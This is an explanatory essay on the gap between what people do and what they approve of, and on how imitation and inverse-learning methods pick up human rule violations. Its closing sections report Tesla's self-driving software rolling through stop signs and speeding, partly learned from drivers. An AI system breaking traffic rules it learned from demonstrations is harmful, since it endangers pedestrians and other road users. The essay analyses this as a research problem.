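# Descriptive and injunctive norms when agents learn from human behavior

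## What is the difference between what people do and what they approve of?

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a situation. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of in that situation. The two usually agree, because people mostly do what those around them think well of, but they can differ, as in driving. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, surveyed American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. About 90% of the drivers believed that the people important to them would disapprove of driving 10 miles per hour (mph) over the limit on a residential street, but 37% said they had done it in the past 30 days.

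The difference matters for artificial agents that learn from people. Such an agent often starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of human behavior, such as driving logs. A log from that residential street contains each car's speed but not what the driver or the residents thought of it. An agent that treats the log as a guide to good conduct can therefore learn to speed from people who disapprove of speeding, though how much of the speeding it picks up depends on the learning method.

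### Four standards on one road

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of), in reply to critics who found the idea of a social norm vague and often contradictory. They argued that people follow descriptive norms because what most others do is evidence of what works, and injunctive norms because of the prospect of praise or blame.

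Two other standards are formal rules, which are written requirements such as speed limits, and personal norms, which are what individuals believe they ought to do regardless of what others do or think.

All four can differ on a single street. Suppose the sign reads 25 mph, but most cars go 33. Residents accept speeds up to about 30 and glare at anyone who drives faster. One driver, who has small children, is convinced that nobody should go above 20 there. The formal rule is 25, the descriptive norm is 33, the injunctive norm is at most about 30, and her personal norm is at most 20. One morning she is late and drives at 33 like most drivers. Her speed matches the descriptive norm but violates the other three standards, and someone who saw only her speed could not work out what those standards are.

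### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses two kinds of expectation to explain why people follow social norms. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. On her account, people follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others will follow it and that enough others think they should too.

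On this view, compliance depends on what others do, which makes it hard to infer norms from behavior. A driver might gladly keep to 25 mph if the rest of the street did, but go 33 because nobody does. She still approves of the rule, but an observer couldn't distinguish her from a driver who never cared about it by her speed alone.

Cialdini and his colleagues showed that the amount people litter can vary widely with their surroundings, even though most people disapprove of littering. In their first experiment, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital parking garage and found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. There was no trash can nearby, so they could either take the handbill with them or drop it. The researchers had sometimes strewn the floor with wrappers, paper cups and cigarette butts, and sometimes cleaned it. When the floor was dirty, 41% of people dropped the handbill,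 compared with 11% when it was clean.

The researchers also varied whether people had a reason to notice the floor. An assistant posing as a passer-by dropped a handbill in front of half of them and just walked past the other half. When the assistant just walked past, 32% of people littered on the dirty floor and 14% on the clean one. When the assistant littered, 54% littered on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one. If people were imitating the assistant, littering should have increased on both floors, but it fell on the clean one. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the dropped handbill drew attention to what most people had evidently done there, and that people then did the same.

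The drop from 14% to 6% was too small to be statistically reliable on its own. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the setting again influenced littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. The larger contrast, between dirty and clean settings, has held up. The researchers took the general disapproval of littering from earlier studies and did not measure it in the garage, but sweeping the floor is unlikely to have changed anyone's view of whether littering is wrong. An observer who had watched only the dirty garage would have learned, correctly, that littering was common there, but would have been mistaken to conclude that people there did not mind it.

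Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested how people choose when what they expect others to do conflicts with what they expect others to think is right. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. They shifted the dictators' expectations toward selfishness or fairness, so that the two kinds of expectation conflicted for some players. In those cases, beliefs about what other dictators did significantly predicted the dictator's own choice, while beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for beliefs about what they did.

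That is a result about one laboratory game, and "no significant effect" is weaker than "no effect". It also concerns what moves people, which is a separate matter from what they endorse. But if Bicchieri and Xiao are right about the direction, a violation can keep itself going without anyone approving of it, because each person who breaks the rule becomes part of the next person's evidence. The driving survey fits this. Drivers who thought speeding, tailgating or phone use was common in their neighborhood were more likely to report similar behavior themselves. (The link could also run the other way, since people who speed may assume that everyone does.)

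### How wide the gap is

Zhang and Steinbach used survey responses collected in July and August 2025 from 2,699 licensed drivers who had driven in the previous 30 days. Drivers reported how much people important to them would approve of a behavior and how often they had done it themselves in the past 30 days. The table shows both answers for six behaviors, in percent of drivers.

| Behavior | Important others would disapprove | ...completely disapprove | Did it at least once | Did it fairly often or regularly |
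|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83 | 41 | 48 | 13 |
| 10 mph over on a residential street | 90 | 53 | 37 | 7 |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 95 | 62 | 28 | 2 |
| Reading a text or email on a phone | 94 | 64 | 38 | 5 |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 98 | 76 | 20 | 1 |
| Driving while possibly over the alcohol limit | 97 | 86 | 7 | under 1 |

Some drivers must have sped despite expecting disapproval. If 83% expect the people close to them to disapprove of driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway and 48% have done it, the two shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of drivers belong to both groups. The same calculation for residential streets gives at least a quarter. The real overlap is probably larger, since these are minimums and people tend to underreport conduct that looks bad.

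The first column is nearly useless for telling the behaviors apart. Its values all fall between 83% and 98%, while the share of drivers who do these things ranges from 7% to 48%. The second column is much more useful, because the behaviors become rarer as complete disapproval rises from 41% to 86%, with phone reading as the one clear exception. How strongly people disapprove seems to provide information that a yes-or-no measure leaves out.

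None of the six violations is a descriptive norm in the strict sense, because fewer than half of drivers commit any one of them even once a month. Milder speeding is more common. A second AAA Foundation study, published in August 2026, found that 79% of Americans speed at least occasionally, according to the car news site Carscoops. AAA (2026) reports in a news release on the same study that three in ten drivers agree that "No one actually drives the speed limit."

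A question about what important people would think measures the driver's belief about an injunctive norm rather than her personal norm. An older edition of the index came closer to measuring personal norms. Claims Journal (2015) reported that 65% of drivers called speeding by 10 mph or more on residential streets completely unacceptable, and 44% admitted to it. For running red lights, the figures were 73% and 36%. Both pairs add up to 109%, so in each case at least 9% of drivers had done something they called completely unacceptable. This minimum overlap is smaller than in 2025, but "completely unacceptable" is a much stricter test than "would disapprove".

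### Approval as a curve

People feel differently about driving 3 mph over the limit and 30 mph over, but a single question about "speeding" hides that difference. Jackson (1963), in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, addressed this problem with the return potential model, which plots approval as a curve. The horizontal axis shows amounts of one kind of behavior in one defined situation. The vertical axis shows the approval or disapproval (the "return") that a person could expect from the relevant others for each amount. The highest point of the curve is the behavior the group likes best. People commonly call that point the norm, but Jackson preferred to use the term for the whole curve.

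In a study of authority in four state mental hospitals, staff from attendants to superintendents answered a questionnaire describing short situations, such as a patient asking his psychiatrist for three days' leave to go home with his wife. They rated six possible responses to each situation, ordered from least to most authoritative, on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly". The curve R(v) is the mean of the ratings r₁(v), r₂(v), ..., rₙ(v) that n people give to amount v of the behavior, where zero on the scale is indifference.

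Three further quantities follow from the ratings:

- The range of tolerable behavior is the stretch where the curve lies above zero.
- Intensity is the total area between the curve and the zero line, on either side of it, and it measures how much the group cares.
- Crystallization is how closely the individual ratings agree with one another.

In *Norms and their relationship to behavior in worksite settings*, Linnan, LaMontagne and colleagues (2005) applied an adapted version to 2,541 employees at 16 manufacturing sites. Norms about safe work practices and smoking were the most intense, and norms about safe work practices were also the most crystallized.

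Driving speed fits the model well. The invented values below illustrate this for a freeway with a 65 mph limit. Approval runs from −4 to +4, and speeds are rounded to the nearest 5 mph.

| Speed (mph) | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean approval R(v) | −3.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Cars per hundred | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 3 |

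The curve peaks at 70 mph, so the speed the group most approves of on this road is illegal. If we draw straight lines between the points, approval rises above zero at about 59 mph and falls below it at 76, and the range of tolerable behavior lies between those speeds. A tolerated violation is a speed v above the limit L for which R(v) is above zero, which here means speeds between 65 and 76 mph. Out of a hundred cars, 65 break the formal rule. The group tolerates 52 of these violations and disapproves of the other 13.

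A driver going 55 breaks no speed limit but still meets disapproval for being slow. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from the second AAA Foundation study, which combined focus groups with a survey of over 16,000 drivers. Participants often saw driving slower than the surrounding traffic as a problem, and 49% of those surveyed agreed that going with the flow was safer for them than obeying the limit.

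In the same study, many participants accepted speeds up to around 10 mph over the limit, and in some circumstances drivers accepted as much as 25 over. They typically expected the police to step in at 10 to 12 over. I would not read too much approval into the 10 mph figure, because it is so close to the point where drivers expected enforcement that they may be calling acceptable whatever they expect to get away with. Avoiding a ticket was the top reason drivers gave for slowing down, at 79%, ahead of avoiding a crash at 72%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding*.

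A mean can also hide disagreement. Steinbach and colleagues sorted drivers into five mindsets, from "Strict Compliance Advocates" (21%), for whom keeping to the limit is part of being a good person, to an "Autonomy-First" group (16%) who think the driver should decide. The invented +0.5 at 75 mph could arise because everyone mildly approves, or equally because the 35% of drivers in the two most cautious groups rate the speed −2.5 while the rest rate it about +2.1. Calling 75 mph "tolerated" is fair in the first case but amounts to siding with a majority in the second, which low crystallization would indicate.

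Jackson's curve also describes potential reactions, before anyone has acted. People who mildly dislike something often say nothing, so the range of speeds that draws no reaction is probably wider than the range where R(v) is above zero.

### Why people break rules they endorse

A gap between conduct and approval can arise for at least four reasons, and they call for different readings of the same behavior.

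One is weakness of will, where the driver thinks the act is wrong and does it anyway. Driving while struggling to stay awake is the clearest candidate in the survey, since 98% expect disapproval and 95% call it very or extremely dangerous, yet 20% did it within a month. The drivers Steinbach and her colleagues studied spoke of the pleasure of handling the car well when speeding, and of using speed to relieve boredom. An act done from weakness of will lies outside the tolerable range on Jackson's graph, and the driver also rates it negatively, so the injunctive norm is intact.

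With tolerated slack, by contrast, the group still accepts the rule but tolerates violations within a margin. This is the best general description of ordinary speeding, since drivers in the August 2026 study mostly viewed speed limits as appropriate but often saw no need to follow them strictly.

Sometimes the rule has lapsed, meaning that it is still officially in force but nobody thinks people should have to follow it. An example is a 40 mph sign that a road crew forgot to remove when the work ended. Lapse and slack look alike in a speed log, but they should respond differently to a change in the limit. Lowering the limit by 5 mph should lower the band of tolerated speeds if there is slack, but leave it unchanged if the rule has lapsed. Lapse is a poor explanation of speeding in general, because most drivers would choose limits only slightly above the present ones. It may explain speeding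 on particular roads, and about one driver in five would raise limits by at least 10%.

The last reason is that breaking a rule is sometimes justified. A parent rushing a choking child to the hospital at 85 mph breaks a rule that she and everyone else on the road endorse, but most of them would approve if they knew why. Jackson draws a separate curve for each situation, so 85 mph can be tolerable on this trip even if it is far outside the tolerable range on an ordinary one. An observer who cannot see the child will mistakenly judge the speed by the curve for an ordinary trip.

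Asking drivers why they speed is of limited help in telling whether their speeding is justified. Many say that keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the limit, which would make their speeding a justified exception. Steinbach and her colleagues class the argument that speeding is safer as a form of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of guilt. The argument may be sound on a crowded freeway, but a driver may offer it just as sincerely on an empty one, where it is an excuse.

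## What does a learner take over when it copies or explains behavior?

A log of behavior records none of these reasons, so a program has to learn from each violation without information on whether the person was weak-willed, in an emergency or doing what everybody there tolerates. Behavior cloning trains an agent to choose the action that people chose in the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or costs that would explain people's behavior, and the agent then acts on them. Inverse constraint learning infers which actions or states people treat as off limits. Agents trained with these methods on the same violations can behave very differently.

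Suppose a thousand pedestrians come, one at a time, to a red light on an empty road, and 600 cross while 400 wait. Suppose also that nearly all of them, if asked, would say people should wait for green. Crossing is then the descriptive norm and waiting is the injunctive norm, but the data contain only what the pedestrians did.

### Behavior cloning

Cloning treats the choice of action as a prediction problem. Training adjusts a policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, to maximize the sum of log π(a|s) over all the recorded choices. At the red light the policy is a single number, the probability p of crossing, and the sum is

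600 ln p + 400 ln(1 − p).

Its slope, 600/p − 400/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.6. The clone crosses 60% of the time, so it has taken over the descriptive norm exactly. (If its designers make it always take the likeliest action, it crosses every time.)

The clone may not behave like any actual pedestrian. If 600 of these people always cross on red and 400 never do, the clone will cross with 60% probability at every red light. A more detailed log would help a little. If it recorded whether a child was standing at the curb, and only 10% of people crossed in front of children, the clone would learn to cross 10% of the time when a child was there. But it would still be learning how often people break the rule, just for more specific situations.

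Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe two weaknesses of cloning that are unrelated to norms. A small error can take the agent off the path that people followed, and it then makes further errors. A cloned policy is also hard to transfer to an environment that works differently. Both are reasons to look for what explains the behavior.

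### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a score for states and actions, that would explain what people did. Many reward functions fit any given behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal.

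A common way to choose among reward functions is to assume that people are more likely to pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. In this Boltzmann model, the probability of a course of action ξ is proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward and β measures rationality. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The learner selects the reward function that makes the recorded behavior most probable.

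Let waiting be worth 0 and crossing be worth 1 − c, where 1 is the value of the time saved and c covers everything that counts against crossing. With β = 1, the model gives

P(cross) = e^(1−c) / (e^(1−c) + 1).

If the cost of crossing, c, were 0, the model would predict that 73% of people cross. Only 60% did, so the fitting raises c until the prediction matches. That happens when 1 − c = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so c = 0.595.

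So far this improves on cloning, because the positive cost is evidence of the rule. That evidence is ambiguous, since an old habit or fear of a fine would produce the same cost. The data also determine only the difference of 0.405 between benefit and cost. Splitting it into a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.595 depends on what we assumed the time was worth.

The problem arises when the agent acts on the reward it has inferred. Crossing is worth 0.405 and waiting is worth 0, so an agent that maximizes this reward crosses at every red light, even though people crossed only 60% of the time.

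The amplification occurs because the model assumes that people choose noisily, but the agent does not choose noisily itself. An agent that drew its actions from the same noisy model would cross 60% of the time, and one with β = 5 would cross 88% of the time. The model also assigns all the pedestrians one reward function, under which crossing is the better option. It therefore treats the choice of the 400 people who waited as a mistake, even though nearly everyone approves of waiting.

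Assuming a different level of rationality would not change the outcome. The inferred cost is 0.19 with β = 0.5 and 0.96 with β = 10, but it stays below 1 whenever most people cross. If instead 400 had crossed and 600 had waited, the cost at β = 1 would be 1.405 and the agent would never cross. In a simple choice like this one, an agent that maximizes an inferred reward always does what most people do. It therefore avoids violations that only a minority commits, such as texting at the wheel, but always commits those of the majority, such as mild speeding on roads where most cars exceed the limit.

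### Inverse constraint learning

Even when the vote favors waiting, the agent has learned a penalty for crossing that saving enough time can outweigh, rather than a prohibition. With a penalty of 1.405, it waits when crossing would save time worth 1, but crosses when it is in more of a hurry and the time is worth 2.

Liu and colleagues make the same point with an example of two routes to a goal. The shorter route earns 10 and the longer one earns 9, yet the experts always take the longer one. A learner can explain this by a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.5, on some spot along the shorter route, or by a ban on that spot. If the longer route's reward later drops to 8, an agent that learned the penalty will take the shorter route, which scores 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the ban will still take the longer one.

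Inverse constraint learning is meant to recover such bans. It usually assumes that the reward is known, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a person was avoiding something forbidden or preferred something else. The method alternates between computing the best policy under the constraints found so far and adding a constraint wherever that policy goes and the experts do not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a robotics paper, describes the second step as training a classifier to separate the states that the learner visits from those that the expert visits.

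Scobee and Sastry gave the problem a probabilistic form. For a set of constraints C and a set of demonstrations D, the likelihood is

P(D | C) = ∏ e^(R(ξ)) · 1_C(ξ) / Z(C),

where the product runs over the demonstrations. The indicator 1_C(ξ) is 1 if ξ respects the constraints and 0 if it breaks them, and Z(C) is the sum of e^(R(ξ)) over everything that C permits. The best C rules out as much tempting behavior as possible without ruling out anything that a demonstrator did.

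At the red light, the known reward is 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting. Without a ban, the probability of crossing is 0.73 and the probability of waiting is 0.27. If all 1,000 pedestrians had waited, the likelihood of the data would be 0.27¹⁰⁰⁰ without a ban and 1 with one, so the method would infer the ban. But the data contain 600 crossings, and a ban gives each crossing a probability of zero. The likelihood with a ban is therefore zero, and the method cannot infer the ban.

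If 999 people wait and one crosses, that single crossing gives the ban on crossing zero likelihood, and the method must reject it. An agent that then maximizes the known reward has no reason to wait and crosses every time, unless a narrower ban survives (such as no crossing by day, if the one person crossed at night).

Scobee and Sastry state this condition and suggest softening it for constraints that people occasionally break. It did no harm in their test with humans, because people don't walk through obstacles. They recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and the method correctly inferred that there was something in the middle, though it also included three spots that were not part of the obstacle. But another of their examples is a speed limit of 100 km/h, which they treat like the limits of a car's engine, as something that no recorded trip would exceed, even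 though traffic surveys suggest that drivers do exceed speed limits.

More recent work still assumes clean data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the method recovers the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, although it is commonly believed to recover only the failures themselves. The paper still starts from experts who kept to the constraint.

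### Allowing for violations

One remedy is to replace the ban with a penalty. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from the question of whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns a penalty, proportional to the severity of the violation, and subtracts it from a known reward, as in the 1 − c of the red-light example. The likelihood is no longer zero, but the learned penalty c is again 0.595, and an agent that maximizes the reward minus this penalty always crosses.

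Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, keep the constraint but require it to hold only on average. In their example, some trips may use more than the limit of 3 units of energy if others use less. They wanted to allow for noisy sensors and possible violations by the experts. Applied to the red light, the method looks for a cost k per crossing, given a fixed limit b on the average cost. The pedestrians' average cost is 0.6k, and the method raises k until this reaches b, so k = b/0.6. An agent that saves as much time as the limit allows then crosses b/k = 60% of the time.

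An average constraint thus prevents the amplification, but the agent then crosses as often as it would under cloning. The table shows how often the agent from each approach crosses for different numbers of violators, assuming that agents with a reward maximize it.

| Method | None of 1,000 people cross | 1 crosses | 400 cross | 600 cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% | 0.1% | 40% | 60% |
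| Inferred reward or penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Inferred hard ban | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint that holds on average | 0% | 0.1% | 40% | 60% |

No row stays at 0% throughout, which is what the injunctive norm would require.

In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers pay more attention to imperfect demonstrators, but they mostly treat their departures as noise or lack of skill. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, use penalty functions to keep the estimate from going wrong when noisy demonstrations do not meet the constraints exactly. In three simulated systems, their method did better than earlier ways of relaxing the constraints. This approach suits a car whose measured position strays a few centimeters over a line, but the 600 pedestrians stepped into the road on purpose.

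*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose controls are too clumsy for the task. Imitation copies their slow, jerky movements, and inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that reflect the same limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) offers a framework for learning from imperfect and mixed demonstrations, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods that give less weight to unreliable demonstrations.

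Norm violations differ from all of these because the violator is often very good at the task. The known reward counts only the time saved, so the 600 who crossed did better on it than the 400 who waited. A method that used that reward to judge demonstrations would discard the ones from people who kept the rule.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. Its method separates the constraints that a group of experts shares from each individual's preferences. This could stop a learner from inferring that something is generally permitted because one person in a hurry did it. But the method looks for constraints common to the experts' behavior, and a rule that 600 out of 1,000 people break is not one of these, even if all 1,000 endorse it.

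Designers can also tell the learner which behavior is bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains simulated robots on a set of good demonstrations, an unsorted mixture and a set of undesirable ones. Cloning the mixture gave an average score of 26. The proposed method scored 79 with the good set and the mixture, and 94 when it also had the undesirable set. The benefit depends on how a method uses the undesirable examples, since another method that had them scored only 9. For norms, labels for good and bad behavior would amount to approval ratings, which someone has to supply from outside the log.

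### Russell's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who with Andrew Ng brought the inverse problem into reinforcement learning, argues that machines should use behavior as evidence about what people want, and need not imitate it or pick up our bad habits. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives the example of a corrupt official who takes bribes so that his children can go to school. Instead of learning to take bribes, a machine that observed him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and it would look for ways to help him that do not hurt anyone else.

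This is a good answer to cloning, but it doesn't change what the agent does at the red light, because the inferred preference still favors crossing by 0.405. Russell also wants the machine to stay uncertain about what people prefer, but that doesn't help much here either. With 1,000 observations, the usual 95% margin of error puts the disutility of crossing between 0.47 and 0.72, well below the 1 at which the agent would wait. Observing more pedestrians would only narrow the range. The serious doubt is whether the model should treat crossing as evidence of what people want rather than of weakness of will, and it may be impossible to tell from behavior alone.

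The bribery case has a better result partly because the official's aim can be met by other means, such as a scholarship. The red-light example leaves out such alternatives. If the machine controlled the traffic signal, it could likewise shorten the red phase on an empty road. This would save the pedestrian the same time without breaking the rule, and would be worth 1 instead of 0.405.

Bribes also harm other people, whose preferences Russell's machine has to consider. Suppose each crossing bothers the bystanders by an amount d, perhaps because their children are watching. If d is greater than 0.405, Russell's principle implies that the machine should wait, which the pedestrians themselves endorse. But the crossing data contain no information about d, so the machine would have to get it from somewhere else, such as the bystanders' reactions or stated opinions.

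### Norms that depend on the past

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) raise a different objection in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. They argue that some norms have no equivalent in a reward function, however good the data. Their example is a robot that looks after a sick person. It must give care if the person's last signal was consent and stop if it was a withdrawal. Each signal has a 10% chance of occurring at any time step, and between signals the robot has to remember which came last.

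Standard inverse reinforcement learning assigns rewards based only on the current state, so the best action also depends only on that state. In this example, the state includes any signal given at that moment and whether the robot has just given care, but not what the person currently wants. Kasenberg and colleagues generated 30 demonstrations of correct behavior, each 30 steps long, and used a standard algorithm to infer a reward from them. Over 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps.

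The experiment supports the argument less well than it seems to. As long as the robot has behaved correctly, whether it has just given care shows what the last signal was, so it doesn't need to remember the signal. It can satisfy the norm using only the current state, by obeying any new signal and otherwise carrying on as before. A reward for each combination of state and action could teach it to do this, but the algorithm in the experiment apparently attached rewards to states alone. Because the next state depended only on the robot's action and on chance, the same action was then best in every state, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

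The general argument still holds, because the state often contains no such clue. Suppose people accept crossing on red after a full cycle without a green light, since the signal is probably broken. If the 600 who crossed had waited that long and the other 400 had just arrived, nobody broke a norm. But if the log records only a red light and an empty road, the learner can't tell that the two groups were in different situations, and it infers a general preference for crossing on red.

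Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers could add the waiting time to the state only if they already knew which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire past would not work either, because no situation would ever occur twice. They accept that a program could learn which facts to remember along with the reward, but say that norm inference, their own alternative, already does this.

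Norm inference searches for a short statement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". The search favors statements that people violate much less often than an agent acting at random would. The consent rule can be written in temporal logic, but searching for it would be slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues did not report running the search on that example.

Comparing people with a random agent also lets the method tolerate some violations. If 5% of pedestrians crossed on red, "never cross on red" would still rate well, because a random agent would cross half the time. When 600 out of 1,000 cross, people break the rule more often than the random agent does, and the method rates "always cross" higher.

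Writing norms down explicitly therefore does not protect a learner from a majority of violators, and some explicit methods fail with even one. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little propose a learner that treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one observed in a given state. If people act differently in that state, the learner treats all the observed actions as permitted. The method assumes that everyone it observes follows the norms. If 1,000 people wait at the light, the learner treats waiting as obligatory, but once a single person crosses, it treats both actions as permitted and can choose the faster one.

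## What have driving systems learned from ordinary drivers?

Nearly all drivers may break the rule at stop signs, and Tesla has described what happens when a network learns from them. In August 2023, its chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) 12, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. Kothari (2023) reports Musk's explanation of the system in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and explicit instructions for things like roundabouts. Version 12 had almost none, and no code instructing the car to stop at a stop sign. Its neural network had learned from videos of people driving Teslas.

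Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. At one intersection, the car still slowed without stopping and rolled over the painted stop line.

If the 0.5% figure is right, a behavior clone makes a full stop at about one stop sign in 200, and an agent that maximizes an inferred reward never makes one. To train a network to make full stops, Tesla had to give them far more influence in training than their share of the data would have given them.

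The figure comes from a remark on a livestream, and it depends heavily on what counts as stopping. A driver who slows to 1 mph and then pulls away probably thinks she has stopped, and a police officer might agree, but a speed sensor records no stop. The figure also groups her with someone who drives through at 15 mph, though other people would surely judge the two differently.

The roll over the line is still the best public example of a violation that a driving system learned from people. If Musk described the software correctly, nobody had programmed the car to do this. The car also slowed, which suggests that it detected the sign and then did what most drivers do. But this was a prototype at one intersection, and a perception error could have looked the same.

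### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

An earlier version of FSD rolled through stop signs because Tesla had written a function that allowed it. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US safety regulator. Tesla's recall report describes a "rolling stop" function that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The function worked only if the owner had switched it on, the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

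Tesla's engineers had chosen each of these conditions by hand, presumably copying the descriptive norm that people roll through quiet intersections. But their version was more careful than human drivers, because it ruled out rolling whenever the software detected a pedestrian nearby. A clone rolls as often as people did in similar scenes, including scenes where the driver hadn't noticed the pedestrian.

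The two kinds of rolling stop also need different fixes. Tesla disabled the 2022 function with a software update. A network that has learned to roll has no separate function to disable, so its developers have to change the training and then test the car at many intersections to see whether the change worked.

### Habit, setting or misreading

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists a good understanding of traffic rules among the properties that emerge from this learning. "High quality" suggests that Tesla selects its examples, but if only 0.5% of people stop fully at stop signs, most of the drivers people consider good also roll through them.

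When such a car breaks a rule, it may have learned the violation from drivers, Tesla or the owner may have chosen a setting that allows it, or the system may have misread a sign. These causes should produce different patterns of behavior. A learned violation should be common only where people commonly commit it. A violation caused by a setting should change abruptly when the setting changes. A car that misreads a sign should behave in a way that would be legal if its reading were correct.

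### Speeding

In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labelers, in a story that Carrier Management also ran. Labelers watch clips from customers' cars, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. Five of them said the clips regularly showed Full Self-Driving (FSD) speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One said that cars regularly went 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced its "Mad Max" mode. Another reported seeing a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not view the clips and relied on the labelers' recollections.

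The driver chooses "Mad Max", as Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) points out, so the setting is at least part of the cause in that case. It may not be the whole cause, because a faster mode could work by letting the network drive more like the fastest people in its training data. Habit is a weaker explanation for the car doing 60, which was 35 mph over the limit, more than drivers in the AAA Foundation's study were willing to accept. A misread limit seems likelier, but we can't be sure from the labeler's account.

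The low priority matters whatever its cause, because labelers supply the judgment that driving logs lack, and their marks cannot correct the network unless someone acts on them.

Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km in Belgium with FSD over three days in July 2026. In the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels, the system exceeded the limit on most segments and averaged 44 km/h, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, puts the share of segments with speeding at 55%. The car's screen showed that the system had recognized the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed 50 as the limit.

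All three causes could produce an average of 44:

- If the system took the limit to be 50, it was driving legally by its own lights. Since the camera had recognized the signs, the error must have come later, perhaps from map data that overruled them.
- At the time, drivers could let the system exceed the limit by up to 50%. That allows 45 km/h in a 30 zone, so a car that knew the limit and used nearly the whole margin would also do about 44.
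- People speed in 30 zones too, and a network trained on their driving could have picked up the habit.

The 50 on the screen suggests a misreading, at least on the segments where it appeared, but this is not conclusive because a network that drives directly from video may not use the displayed number.

A later update makes a better test possible. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, whose approval Belgium recognizes, approved an update that cuts the maximum margin from 50% to 10%. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. Johanna.be could repeat its drive with the margin at zero. If the car still averaged 44 where the screen displayed 50, the likely cause would be a misread limit. If it slowed to 30, a misreading would be less likely, but the test wouldn't show whether the new cap had removed a setting or only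 held back a learned habit.

The Belgian testers also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. The network may have learned to do this from legal driving. Passing a cyclist with enough room is allowed on most streets, and a system that learned it there would break the law on a street with a special ban, even if it had never copied a violation. The group, which has an interest in strict rules, also credited the system with cautious and courteous behavior around pedestrians and cyclists.

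Some of the speeding is intentional. In its European application, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected limit in certain cases, so that the car can keep pace with surrounding traffic. Tesla supports the request with 708 randomly selected European samples in which the system drove above the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases among them, it was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. (The European Transport Safety Council, in ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), asks the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions.)

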